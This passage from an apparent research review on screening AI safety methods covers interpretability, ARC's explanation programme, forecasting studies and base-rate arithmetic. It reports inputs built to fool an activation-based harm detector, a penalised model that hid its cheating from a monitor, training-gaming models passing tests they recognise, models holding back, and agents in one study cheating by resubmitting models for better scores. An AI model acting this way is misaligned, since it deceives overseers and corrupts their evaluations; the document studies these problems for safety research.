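Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. Suppose a component has $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$. In the intact model it contributes −1, so it works against the correct answer. Without the signal it contributes 0.5. Someone who only ablated the neurons would see the component appear to compensate for the loss, although the way it responds to the signal has not changed.

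Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The size of the slope correlated with how closely the component's weights matched those of the main neurons, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. So a researcher might be able to predict from the weights alone how strongly a component will respond to the damage, but not whether it will compensate or make the damage worse. This is the most useful finding for screening, but it comes from one task and from components that Ahmad and colleagues chose for writing words related to truth.

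These results may be compatible. Gong and colleagues' proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup, and real backups may rarely be so. When Ahmad and colleagues examined ten heads in the same GPT-2 circuit, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were already opposing the main signal. Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation, and that may still be true of ordinary text.

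### Structure that changes with scale or design

Some safety researchers argue that explanations of one network will also fail to carry over to later systems. They say mechanism can support safety claims only if the structures researchers study stay stable as AI becomes more capable and are a reliable guide to behaviour. They doubt both, and they expect competition to favour whatever designs work best, whether or not anyone can understand them.

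The system around a network can change even if the network doesn't. Developers increasingly run models as agents with tools and external memory, and a detector that recognises plans in a model's activations might miss a plan that the agent keeps in a file and reads back in pieces. New architectures can also require changes to the tools used to analyse models. Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, processes text through recurrent updates and has no explicit attention. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to adapt the Transformer tools to use them on Mamba.

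AI may eventually design systems that work in ways people wouldn't think to look for. In 1996, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell two tones apart. Some parts of the finished circuit were not wired to the path from input to output, but they were essential because the circuit relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An explanation based on the wiring diagram would have left those parts out.

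Experiments on existing language models also suggest that the same behaviour can have many internal forms. Bailey and colleagues (2024) optimised inputs that made a model produce harmful text while a detector classified the model's activations as harmless. They then repeatedly retrained the detector on these attacks and optimised new ones against it. The attacks still succeeded after more than 70 rounds.

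The best reply is that architectures have changed slowly so far, and that methods can carry over when particular explanations don't. Ali and colleagues did get their tools to work on Mamba. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano recalls that in 2016, before Transformers existed, he described a large neural network with simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, trained by reinforcement learning. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026, and expects even smaller changes between now and broadly superhuman AI. (He is grading his own forecast, and the description was quite general.)

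This is a decent reason to keep studying today's networks, but a weaker reason to trust a judgment about a new model that relies on an explanation of an old one. Persona directions shift even during the pre-training of a single model, so a researcher should repeat the measurement on the model she plans to change, which usually takes little effort.

### Right predictions for the wrong reason

A prediction can also come true in a way that gives false confidence. Christiano uses the term "training-gaming" for a model that pursues whatever behaviour training is most likely to reinforce. Suppose a screen predicts that penalising harmful actions will stop a model from taking them, and the model then behaves perfectly in every test. A model that had become averse to harm would do this, but so would a training-gaming model that recognised the tests. How much the result should change a developer's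 mind depends on how likely each of them was to pass:

$$\frac{P(\text{gaming} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{averse} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{gaming})}{P(\text{averse})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{gaming})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{averse})}$$

If both would certainly pass, the last fraction is 1, and the test doesn't change the odds. Baker and colleagues' penalised model was a milder case: it stopped setting off the monitor mostly by no longer writing about its cheating.

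Christiano worries that training could make this worse. An AI whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in evaluations, so it might look better than a model that merely seeks reward. If training happened to push a capable model towards that goal, further training would reinforce the change. He doesn't claim this will happen, and says it isn't clear whether scaling up current training would produce models that robustly seek reward.

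He does think training-gaming might emerge in very capable models however developers arrange the details of training. If so, every method that works by adjusting those details would fail together. A researcher who screened the methods one at a time could miss this, because no single mechanism claim would look wrong.

### ARC's plan to explain networks automatically

Christiano believes that our inability to understand neural networks is at the root of the alignment problem, and ARC is trying to make them understandable. It wants to find mechanistic explanations for how a network behaves in training, use them to predict how it will generalise, and use those predictions to define a better loss function.

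ARC means something unusual by "explanation". According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, researchers should judge their understanding of a network by whether it lets them estimate the network's outputs better than random sampling does. The explanation itself would be in a formal language, and could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to read. An algorithm would take the explanation and use it to estimate an average such as

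$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\, C(M(x)) \,\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$ and $C$ is a program that scores the output. Number theory has a familiar example of this kind of estimate. To find out how common prime numbers are near a million, one could test random numbers, but a mathematician can work out that about one in 14 is prime without testing any.

Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets, one of which is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. If a simulation of billiard balls shows them gathering on one side of the table, the result may be surprising at first, but in essentially every such case people have eventually understood why. Nobody can explain a language model's success rate on random maths problems in this way, and researchers can find the rate only by running the model. Christiano thinks neural networks are more complex than other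 computational systems but not different in kind, and that this bet is very likely to be right.

The other bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent discovers far more complex behaviour, so ARC hopes it could find the explanations too. Christiano calls this bet much riskier and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

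He gives only about a 10% chance to the most ambitious goals, which include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data and using those explanations to answer questions that sampling can't. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months of his August 2026 announcement.

In reply to a question about chess programs, ARC described how such an explanation could expose a model that holds back. The explanation has to include whatever causes the model to lose, so the estimator would give a lower chance of winning for games where the model wasn't trying, though its output would never state that the model wasn't trying. Similarly, a developer could ask how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. ARC admits that this would miss a takeover so well hidden that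 no investigation could detect it.

One commenter made the more basic objection that even a complete explanation of a network doesn't determine which of its features matter for alignment. Whether an action serves someone's intentions depends on what the person wanted and on circumstances outside the model. ARC's approach does leave people to choose the question, and the hidden takeover example shows that this choice can be hard.

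### What ARC can explain so far

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success in estimating the average output of an untrained network made only of MLP layers, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Researchers would usually run the network on many random inputs and take the mean, but ARC's algorithm works from the weights and never runs the network.

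The calculation is easy for a single neuron. Suppose it adds three times one input to four times another, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If both inputs are independent and follow a standard bell curve, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and the average output is

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 1.99$$

An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29, and reducing that error tenfold would take a hundred times as many samples.

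The calculation gets harder deeper in the network, because the outputs of earlier layers no longer follow a bell curve and may depend on one another. ARC's published code therefore passes cumulants from layer to layer. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution, starting with its mean and variance. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its distribution stays close to a bell curve and a few cumulants describe it well. This is presumably why the method does best on wide networks, where ARC found it more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice.

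A random network, though, has no learned mechanism to explain. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), calls trained networks a key challenge and suggests that explaining them will probably require access to the training process as well as the final weights. Even for random networks, it is an open question whether the method can match sampling when the network is very deep or narrow. The method also needs a formula for the inputs, and nobody has one for real text.

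Trained networks remain difficult even when they are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into another with 432 and failed to understand it fully. (A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have derived that model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but hasn't published the code.)

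ARC's test may be unusually strict. It requires estimating the model's loss without sampling, at least as accurately as sampling would with the same computing power. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, calls this an intermediate target and says it can be surprisingly difficult even for such small models. ARC says that understanding models with a few hundred weights probably has to become "pretty easy" before anyone can fully understand models with billions. The low odds on the riskier bet therefore look reasonable, or perhaps slightly too high.

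### Whether partial understanding is enough

Many interpretability researchers think safety work can proceed without full explanations. Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic approach, in which researchers aim at safety interventions and measure progress on proxy tasks, and contrast it with the ambitious search for complete understanding. Méloux and colleagues write that, on the pragmatic view, uniqueness "is not essential if the explanations meet functional goals", such as predicting or controlling a model's behaviour.

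Wu and colleagues took this position in 2024 to defend a method for matching algorithms to parts of a network. Critics had argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways, producing an explanation that misrepresented how the network normally worked. One reply from Wu and colleagues was that the explanation still allowed researchers to predict and manipulate the model. If an explanation only needs to do that, it doesn't matter much that 45,000 rival explanations exist.

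This seems right for many screens. A developer who uses projection difference to choose between datasets needs a reliable ranking, but not a full account of what the sycophancy direction does.

The pragmatic view is much less convincing when a safety method must work in conditions nobody can test. An explanation that meets its functional goals has met them only on the inputs researchers tried, and a training-gaming model could fit the explanation on those inputs but behave differently on others. Christiano also points out that detecting misalignment doesn't show how to fix it, and that existing remedies may stop working no matter how much effort developers put into them.

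ARC's researchers say that both their own approach and traditional attempts at full understanding are extremely hard, and that they understand why others prefer something more pragmatic. People screening methods today have only partial explanations to work with. They can still use these explanations if they note which models and inputs each one has been checked on and treat any prediction beyond that range as a guess.

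## How accurately researchers and language models predict results

Since 2025, researchers have asked people and language models to predict the results of experiments and then counted how often they were right. This gives better evidence than the emergent misalignment survey, which only measured surprise. Most of the predictions so far concern machine learning in general, and there is less evidence about safety methods.

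### Choosing the better of two ideas

In the simplest test, a researcher or language model reads descriptions of two ideas for the same goal and predicts which one scored higher. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) took such pairs from AI conference papers. A pair might be two methods for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer harmful requests. The descriptions left out all results, and the idea that won on more benchmarks counted as the better one.

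Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge a subset of 45 pairs on language models. About two thirds had published on their topic, and they spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The panels' majority votes were right 48.9% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. On the same pairs, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs and given it a tool for finding related papers.

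These figures are rough because they come from only 45 pairs. The panels got 22 right and the model got 29. The standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the panels' true accuracy could be as high as 60%. Wen and colleagues also got 60% when they picked the best researcher for each topic after seeing the answers. The paper gives one score for all five topics, including alignment. Each topic had at most 12 pairs, so a separate score for alignment would mean little.

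The researchers agreed with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would each agree with their majority about 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts toward it. The panels therefore had little common judgement to pool. Researchers also often chose the worse idea in a pair because it was more mathematical.

The fine-tuned model did better on the full test set of 1,585 pairs, with 77% accuracy. At least one idea in every pair appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model couldn't simply have memorized the result. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and stronger reasoning models did little better. The untuned models may have had a little skill, although Wen and colleagues describe these results as no better than guessing. They showed each pair in both orders and counted the answer as wrong if it changed, so a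 model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, found that much smaller models can learn the task too. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and fine-tuned models with 8 billion weights. The best reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without fine-tuning. Their main test set covers the same years as the training set, so some of the results may have been in the models' pre-training data. But they report that the skill also carried over to newer pairs from other fields and to pairs Wen's group collected.

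Comparing these pairs is an easier and narrower problem than screening a safety method, which requires judging whether the method will work at all. Both ideas in a pair come from published papers, so neither is likely to be a complete failure. Wen and colleagues ran a small test closer to screening, using 33 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, about half written by a language model and the rest by researchers. Experts had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The fine-tuned model correctly predicted whether an idea would beat an existing method for 21 of the 33 (63.6%), which is encouraging but could be due to luck.

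The ideas came from a project led by Chenglei Si, in which researchers had also judged them on paper. Such judgements don't necessarily match experimental results. Mule and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si's group as evidence that ideas generated by language models often fail to bring real improvements. Reviewers often give higher ratings to novel and exciting ideas, but Wen and colleagues consider these qualities largely independent of whether an idea works.

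### Predicting how much an idea will help

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict scores, because choosing correctly between two ideas doesn't show how large the difference is. Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight small machine-learning tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score, and half were meant to worsen it while still looking like something a competent researcher would suggest.

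Given the existing program, its score, the idea and the new code, five models then predicted the result of each change. Bansal and colleagues analysed the 269 ideas that remained after they excluded failed runs and unusable predictions. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, reached an $R^2$ of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the outcomes shared about half their variation, and it predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas. The weakest, Kimi K3, reached an $R^2$ of 0.13 and predicted the right direction for 69%.

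Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Opus 5.5 had an $R^2$ of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 to 0.02. A forecaster's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on a new kind of problem, and safety methods are one for all of these models.

Some errors came from reasonable arguments. When asked to propose a change that would fail, GPT-6 Astra suggested much stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, for the dog-breed classifier. Opus 5.5 also predicted a large drop in the score, but it improved substantially. When asked for harmful changes, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each produced changes that helped 15% of the time. When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%.

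#### What an imperfect ranking is worth

Researchers often want only to choose the most promising idea from a long list. According to Bansal and colleagues, the idea a forecaster ranks highest achieves, on average, a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea.

The rule assumes that predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, with a correlation of $r = \sqrt{R^2}$. An idea whose prediction lies $z$ standard deviations above the average prediction then has an expected outcome $rz$ standard deviations above the average outcome. Suppose the highest of $n$ predictions lies $m_n$ standard deviations above the average one. The best of $n$ outcomes lies equally far above the average outcome, so if $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, the ratio of the two expected gains is

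$$\frac{r\, m_n\, \sigma}{m_n\, \sigma} = r = \sqrt{R^2}$$

The number of ideas cancels out. For Opus 5.5 the ratio is $\sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$, and for Kimi K3 it is about 0.36.

Ranking ideas well helps much less when most of them are bad. If the outcomes of ten ideas have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best idea lies about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, above the average. The idea that Opus 5.5 ranks first would lie about 2.2 points above the average. If the average idea has no effect, this is a good result for a forecast that explains only half the variation. But if the average idea lowers the score by 2 points, the best one raises it by only 1.1 points and the top-ranked one by about 0.2.

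The bell curve is also only an approximation, because most of the changes had small effects and a few had large ones. If a list contains one excellent idea and many useless ones, the outcome depends mostly on whether the forecaster recognises the excellent one.

#### Whether the forecasts are too cautious

Bansal and colleagues also found that every model underestimated large changes. For a change of 2 standard deviations, the line they fitted for Opus 5.5 gives a prediction of about 1.2. This doesn't affect the ranking, because shrinking all predictions by the same factor keeps their order the same.

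A researcher shouldn't respond by scaling the forecasts up, though. The largest changes are partly due to things the forecaster couldn't have known, so even an ideal forecaster with incomplete information would seem to underestimate them. Someone using a forecast needs the opposite comparison, which is how large the actual change tends to be after a given prediction. The two slopes multiply to $R^2$, and the slope for Opus 5.5 in the published direction is 0.61, so the one she needs is

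$$\frac{0.49}{0.61} \approx 0.80$$

When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 1 point, the actual improvement would therefore average about 0.8 points, so by this measure its forecasts were slightly too large. The same calculation gives between 0.6 and 0.75 points for the other four models.

All of these results come from small tasks, with runs of at most 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the unexplained variation is noise that no forecaster could predict. They conclude that the predictions can help researchers decide which ideas to run first, but can't replace running them.

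### Thirty ideas from safety researchers

The best evidence about safety methods comes from a study in Anthropic's fellowship programme that wasn't designed to measure forecasting. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked 28 people for training methods that would reduce a specific kind of bad behaviour in a small model (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and all had written a paper on at least one of the behaviours studied. Each chose the problem they were most confident of solving and had up to eight hours per idea, but couldn't run experiments and revise it. Submitting an idea was therefore an implicit forecast that it would work.

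Chen and colleagues received 30 ideas for seven problems. They implemented each idea, trained the model three times with different random seeds, and measured the result on several safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closed, a measure much like the one in the weak-to-strong study.

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, and it is zero if the method fails to improve one or more of the benchmarks. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 0% of three gaps scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 37%. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

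Five AI agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the same problems. For up to 48 hours, they could propose a method, train the model for about half an hour, see the score and try again.

| Problem | Human ideas | Did any score above zero? | Best automated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception under pressure | 6 | Yes | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | Yes | 67% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Yes | 26% |
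| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | Yes | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | No | 41% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) | 5 | No | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | No | 60% |

So at least four of the 30 ideas worked to some extent, and at least ten scored zero. The successes were often modest, with the best human idea closing about 10% of the gap for jailbreaks and 12% for sycophancy. Some ideas that scored zero may still have had an effect. The only idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but scored zero because it did too much damage to the model's other abilities. Still, experienced researchers who had chosen their own problem and had a full working day often proposed methods that failed this test.

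The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from results and the researchers couldn't. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods for most problems, and the highest of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise above their true value.

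In a separate audit, an AI auditor held conversations with the trained models and rated their worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the method with the highest benchmark score got 5.7 and one near the middle of the ranking got 5.4, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model. The agents had found methods that helped, but the top-ranked method did no better in the audit than the mid-ranked one. Some agents also tried to exploit the noise by submitting the same model again in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues confirmed.

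Chen and colleagues tested whether researchers' ideas gave the agents a better starting point. The 30 runs that each began with one human idea had similar results to the 30 that began without one. When five agents working on jailbreaks were given five different human ideas, they tried a wider range of methods at first than agents that shared one idea. That difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run most of the methods were of the same kind. Because every run also began with a survey of the published literature, these results suggest that one more idea adds little for an agent that can read the literature and test quickly, not that human ideas are useless.

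The best human idea for reducing deception shows that reasoning from mechanism can also succeed. Its proposer noted that the model answered plain questions correctly but contradicted those answers when the user added pressure, so it evidently contained the correct information. In an earlier experiment on the same model, replacing its activations under pressure with those from the plain question had raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The proposer concluded that the model should learn to answer the pressured question as it answers the plain one. The proposer reached this idea without running any tests, and the best automated method for reducing deception uses the same core mechanism.

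Predicting whether a gain would carry over to other tests was harder. Chen and colleagues had three teams of agents work on jailbreaks, with each team optimising for a single benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the three benchmarks. Each team's winning method brought almost no average improvement on tests the team hadn't optimised for. Methods tuned on several benchmarks did carry over, including to models up to 4.7 times larger.

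Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 develop training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more promising than that of the weak-to-strong study, whose method brought no clear gain on a production model. However, the agents optimised for scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65% figure, and that audit covers only ten known problems.

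### Agreement among safety researchers

For many safety proposals, there is no benchmark to settle whether an idea was good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, therefore measured whether language models can predict which proposals experienced safety researchers prefer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, which were mostly based on real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience then judged them:

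1. Four researchers independently gave each proposal a score from 1 to 5 and stated how confident they were.
2. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least 2 points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear.

This left 92 pairs. To estimate how well people do on them, Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion. The scores agreed with the preference 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

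The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance. All the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce, the lowest at about 41%. The models did poorly partly because they put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs of proposals written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%.

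The 77% figure for humans applies only to clear cases. Before discussion and without filtering, researchers agreed with an outside colleague's preference 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when they were strongly confident after a discussion, but neither confidence nor discussion helped much alone. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and others were about how well a technique would work. These results are a reason to screen methods by having two people write down separate verdicts and then discuss them, and to distrust any verdict that neither person holds confidently.

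*TASTE* shows how well models can imitate expert judgement of safety research, but not how often that judgement correctly predicts an experiment's result. A model that matched the researchers' preferences perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. The researchers also judged how important the problem was and how useful the result would be, so they could reasonably prefer a proposal they thought less likely to work.

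### Whether stating a mechanism improves a forecast

None of these studies tests whether forecasters are more accurate when they know why a method is supposed to work. Bansal and colleagues came closest, by showing the models either the idea alone or the idea with its code. The three strongest forecasters did better with the code, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The models could also learn from the code exactly what the change was, which isn't the same as learning why it should help.

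The question is also hard to answer with their dataset. The prompt for harmful changes asked for the reason a supporter would give, while the prompt for improvements asked only what to change and how. Ideas with a stated reason were therefore more likely to be ones the proposer expected to fail.

The evidence on whether forecasters benefit from reasoning of their own is mixed. Wen and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 to write out an argument before its prediction, and its accuracy was 48%, compared with 77% when it learned to give only the answer. They suspect that the arguments it learned from were unsound, since the untrained model had written them. Mule and colleagues used better arguments and reached 71%, still below the 77% their model reached when it gave only answers. By contrast, more reasoning raised Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49 and Fable 5's accuracy on *TASTE* from 48% to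 60%.

These results suggest that a good forecast may depend on patterns in past results that are hard to put into words, and that an explicit argument helps only forecasters who can tell whether it is sound. *SoundnessBench* (2026) notes that most earlier benchmarks measure results or later signs of success, not whether a study's method is valid. A forecaster could do well on them by recognising the kinds of idea that usually succeed, without understanding their mechanisms. That skill would be less useful for a new kind of safety method, which has no past results to learn from.

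The automated researchers' records would allow a direct test. Before training, the agents wrote a short paper on every method, including the motivation for it, and couldn't change the paper after seeing the score. Chen and colleagues collected 1,601 of these papers. Someone could give half of a group of forecasters the complete papers, give the other half the same papers without the motivation, and compare how well each half predicts the scores.

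## When screening pays: base rates, errors and the cost of a test

A forecaster who is often wrong can still save researchers work. Doctors use a cheap, imperfect blood test to decide which patients need an expensive scan, and the same arithmetic applies to screening AI safety methods for plausibility before testing them.

### Counting the errors

A screen can reject a method that would have worked, or pass one that will fail. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of working methods it passes, and its specificity $c$ is the share of failing methods it rejects. The result also depends on the base rate $b$, the share of all proposed methods that would work if somebody tested them. Bayes' formula combines these into the chance that a method which passed the screen will work:

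$$P(\text{works} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)(1-c)}$$

Suppose researchers have 100 proposals, and 10 of them would work. Their screen passes 80% of the working methods and rejects 70% of the rest, so 8 working methods pass along with 27 that will fail. A method that passes has about a 23% chance of working. With the screen, the researchers run about 4.4 tests for each working method they find, compared with 10 if they tested everything.

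The price is two working methods that nobody will test. The screen saves 65 tests, so even if it costs nothing to run, it pays only when a working method is worth less than 65/2, or 32.5 tests. In general, if screening one proposal costs as much as $k$ tests, the value of a working method has to be below

$$1 + \frac{(1-b)\,c - k}{b\,(1-s)}$$

In the example, if screening a proposal costs a tenth as much as testing it, this limit falls to 27.5. If screening costs 0.65 times as much as testing, the limit falls to zero, because screening 100 proposals then costs as much as the 65 tests it saves.

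The limit also changes a great deal with the base rate. Here is the same free screen for three base rates:

| Base rate | Chance that a passed method works | Tests per working method, without and with the screen | Screening pays if a working method is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6% | 100 and 38 | 347.5 tests |
| 10% | 23% | 10 and 4.4 | 32.5 tests |
| 50% | 73% | 2 and 1.4 | 4.5 tests |

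When only one idea in a hundred works, a method that passes the screen will still almost certainly fail, but screening is usually worthwhile because it prevents so many useless tests. When half of all ideas work, researchers should skip the screen unless a working method is worth the effort of only a few tests.

These limits assume that every additional working method has value. Researchers who need only one, and have plenty of proposals, can reject a good method because they will find another. For them, the screen in the example is worth using as long as screening a proposal takes less than 0.45 of the resources needed to test it. Developers of safety methods are probably not in this position, since several methods that fail under different conditions protect much better than one.

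A screen no better than chance passes working and failing methods equally often, so $s = 1 - c$ and the formula reduces to $b$. If it passes 35 of the 100 proposals, 3.5 of those will work on average, and the researchers still run 10 tests for each working method. Discarding 65 proposals at random would do as well. A screen this poor is a realistic worry, because panels of experts did no better than a coin toss at choosing between pairs of research ideas.

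Nobody has measured all these quantities for safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), safety researchers submitted 30 ideas, of which at least 4 and at most 20 worked to some extent. That would put the base rate between 13% and 67%. But the researchers had already picked the ideas they believed in, so the rate for unselected ideas is presumably lower.

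### Which step to check first

So far the screen has been a single judgement, but researchers can also check one link of a mechanism claim at a time. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt works out a good order for this in *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, where he considers projects with several steps that must all succeed. He used to start with the easiest steps, and often finished them before hitting an obstacle in the hard part that made him scrap the whole plan.

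Steinhardt's rule is to begin with the step that gives the most information per unit of time. This isn't always the hardest step, because a step can be laborious and still almost certain to succeed. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while a hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the easy task comes first and fails, the hard one can be skipped, so the expected saving is 0.1 × 240, or 24 minutes. The expected saving in the other order is 0.6 × 30, or 18 minutes. The easy task should therefore come first, but if the hard one took only two hours, the order would reverse.

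This calculation leads to a simple rule for any number of independent steps. If step $i$ takes time $T_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, the steps with the largest value of

$$\frac{1 - p_i}{T_i}$$

should come first. The rule assumes that a failure shows only at the end of a step. Steinhardt also considers failures that can show at any moment, which replaces the numerator with $-\ln p_i$. The hard task then comes out slightly ahead (0.23 per hour against 0.21). Since he says that such probabilities are made up anyway, a difference this small shouldn't decide anything.

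The larger gain comes from finding a quick way to learn whether a step is feasible before carrying it out, which Steinhardt calls de-risking. To check the doubtful link in the monitor proposal, a researcher could take a model that already cheats, delete the plan from its reasoning, let it continue and count how often it still edits the tests. Suppose this takes a day and has a 50% chance of exposing a failure, while the full training run takes three weeks and has a 20% chance of failing for other reasons. Dividing the chance of failure by the time taken gives 0.5 per day for the small experiment and about 0.01 per day for the training run.

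Steinhardt also recommends measuring how well a method could work at best, by replacing a difficult component with a version that cheats. Someone who wants to train a model against a lie detector could first use a simulated detector that looks up the true answers. If the model doesn't become honest even then, improving the real detector won't help.

He sets a high standard for ruling an idea out. A feeling that it won't work isn't enough to reject it, but it is a good reason to look for an argument that it can't work. If he can't find one, he often becomes more optimistic. A single failed experiment also rules out very little, because it tests only one of many possible versions of an approach. A researcher needs to know why that version failed before rejecting similar methods.

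### Small runs as a second screen

The same arithmetic applies to toy models and short training runs. Suppose the 35 methods that passed the screen on paper each get a small run that uses a tenth of the resources of a full test, and 7 of the 8 working methods and 9 of the 27 others pass. The researchers then run 16 full tests, and the 35 small runs use the resources of another 3.5. That is about 2.8 full tests per working method found, compared with 4.4 after the paper screen alone, but the researchers lose one more working method.

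The weak-to-strong study of April 2026, in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, gives some informal support for screening ideas before testing them fully. Wen and colleagues found during development that the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and full training. When the agents chose their own workflow, they tested an idea's central assumption in a quick experiment and trained fully only if it held. Committing in advance to a large pool of specific ideas also worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled were ineffective. The researchers say they haven't validated these observations at full scale.

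Small runs also produce errors, some of them systematic. In Wen and colleagues' study, approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were too weak for them. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models. A small run would reject such methods no matter how often researchers repeated it. A short run can also wrongly pass a method, as would have happened if Baker and colleagues had stopped their monitor experiment early.

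### What medicine has counted

Bringing a drug through every stage of development usually costs more than $2 billion and takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales*, a review of genetics in drug development. Companies therefore have strong reasons to judge a drug's mechanism before testing it, and researchers have counted the results of doing so.

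The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Heart attack survivors whose hearts often produce extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 patients with at least six extra beats an hour and first tried the drugs on them. In 1,727 patients (75%), one of three drugs suppressed the extra beats. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to that drug or a placebo.

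After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking the corresponding placebo (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia were 3.6 times as common with the drugs. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. In the final analysis, summarised in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

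The investigators had confirmed the early link in the mechanism before the comparison began, since they included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. The mistake was expecting fewer extra beats to mean fewer deaths. In *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, Pratt and Moye call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from arrhythmia. Even in the final report, the investigators couldn't explain the additional deaths.

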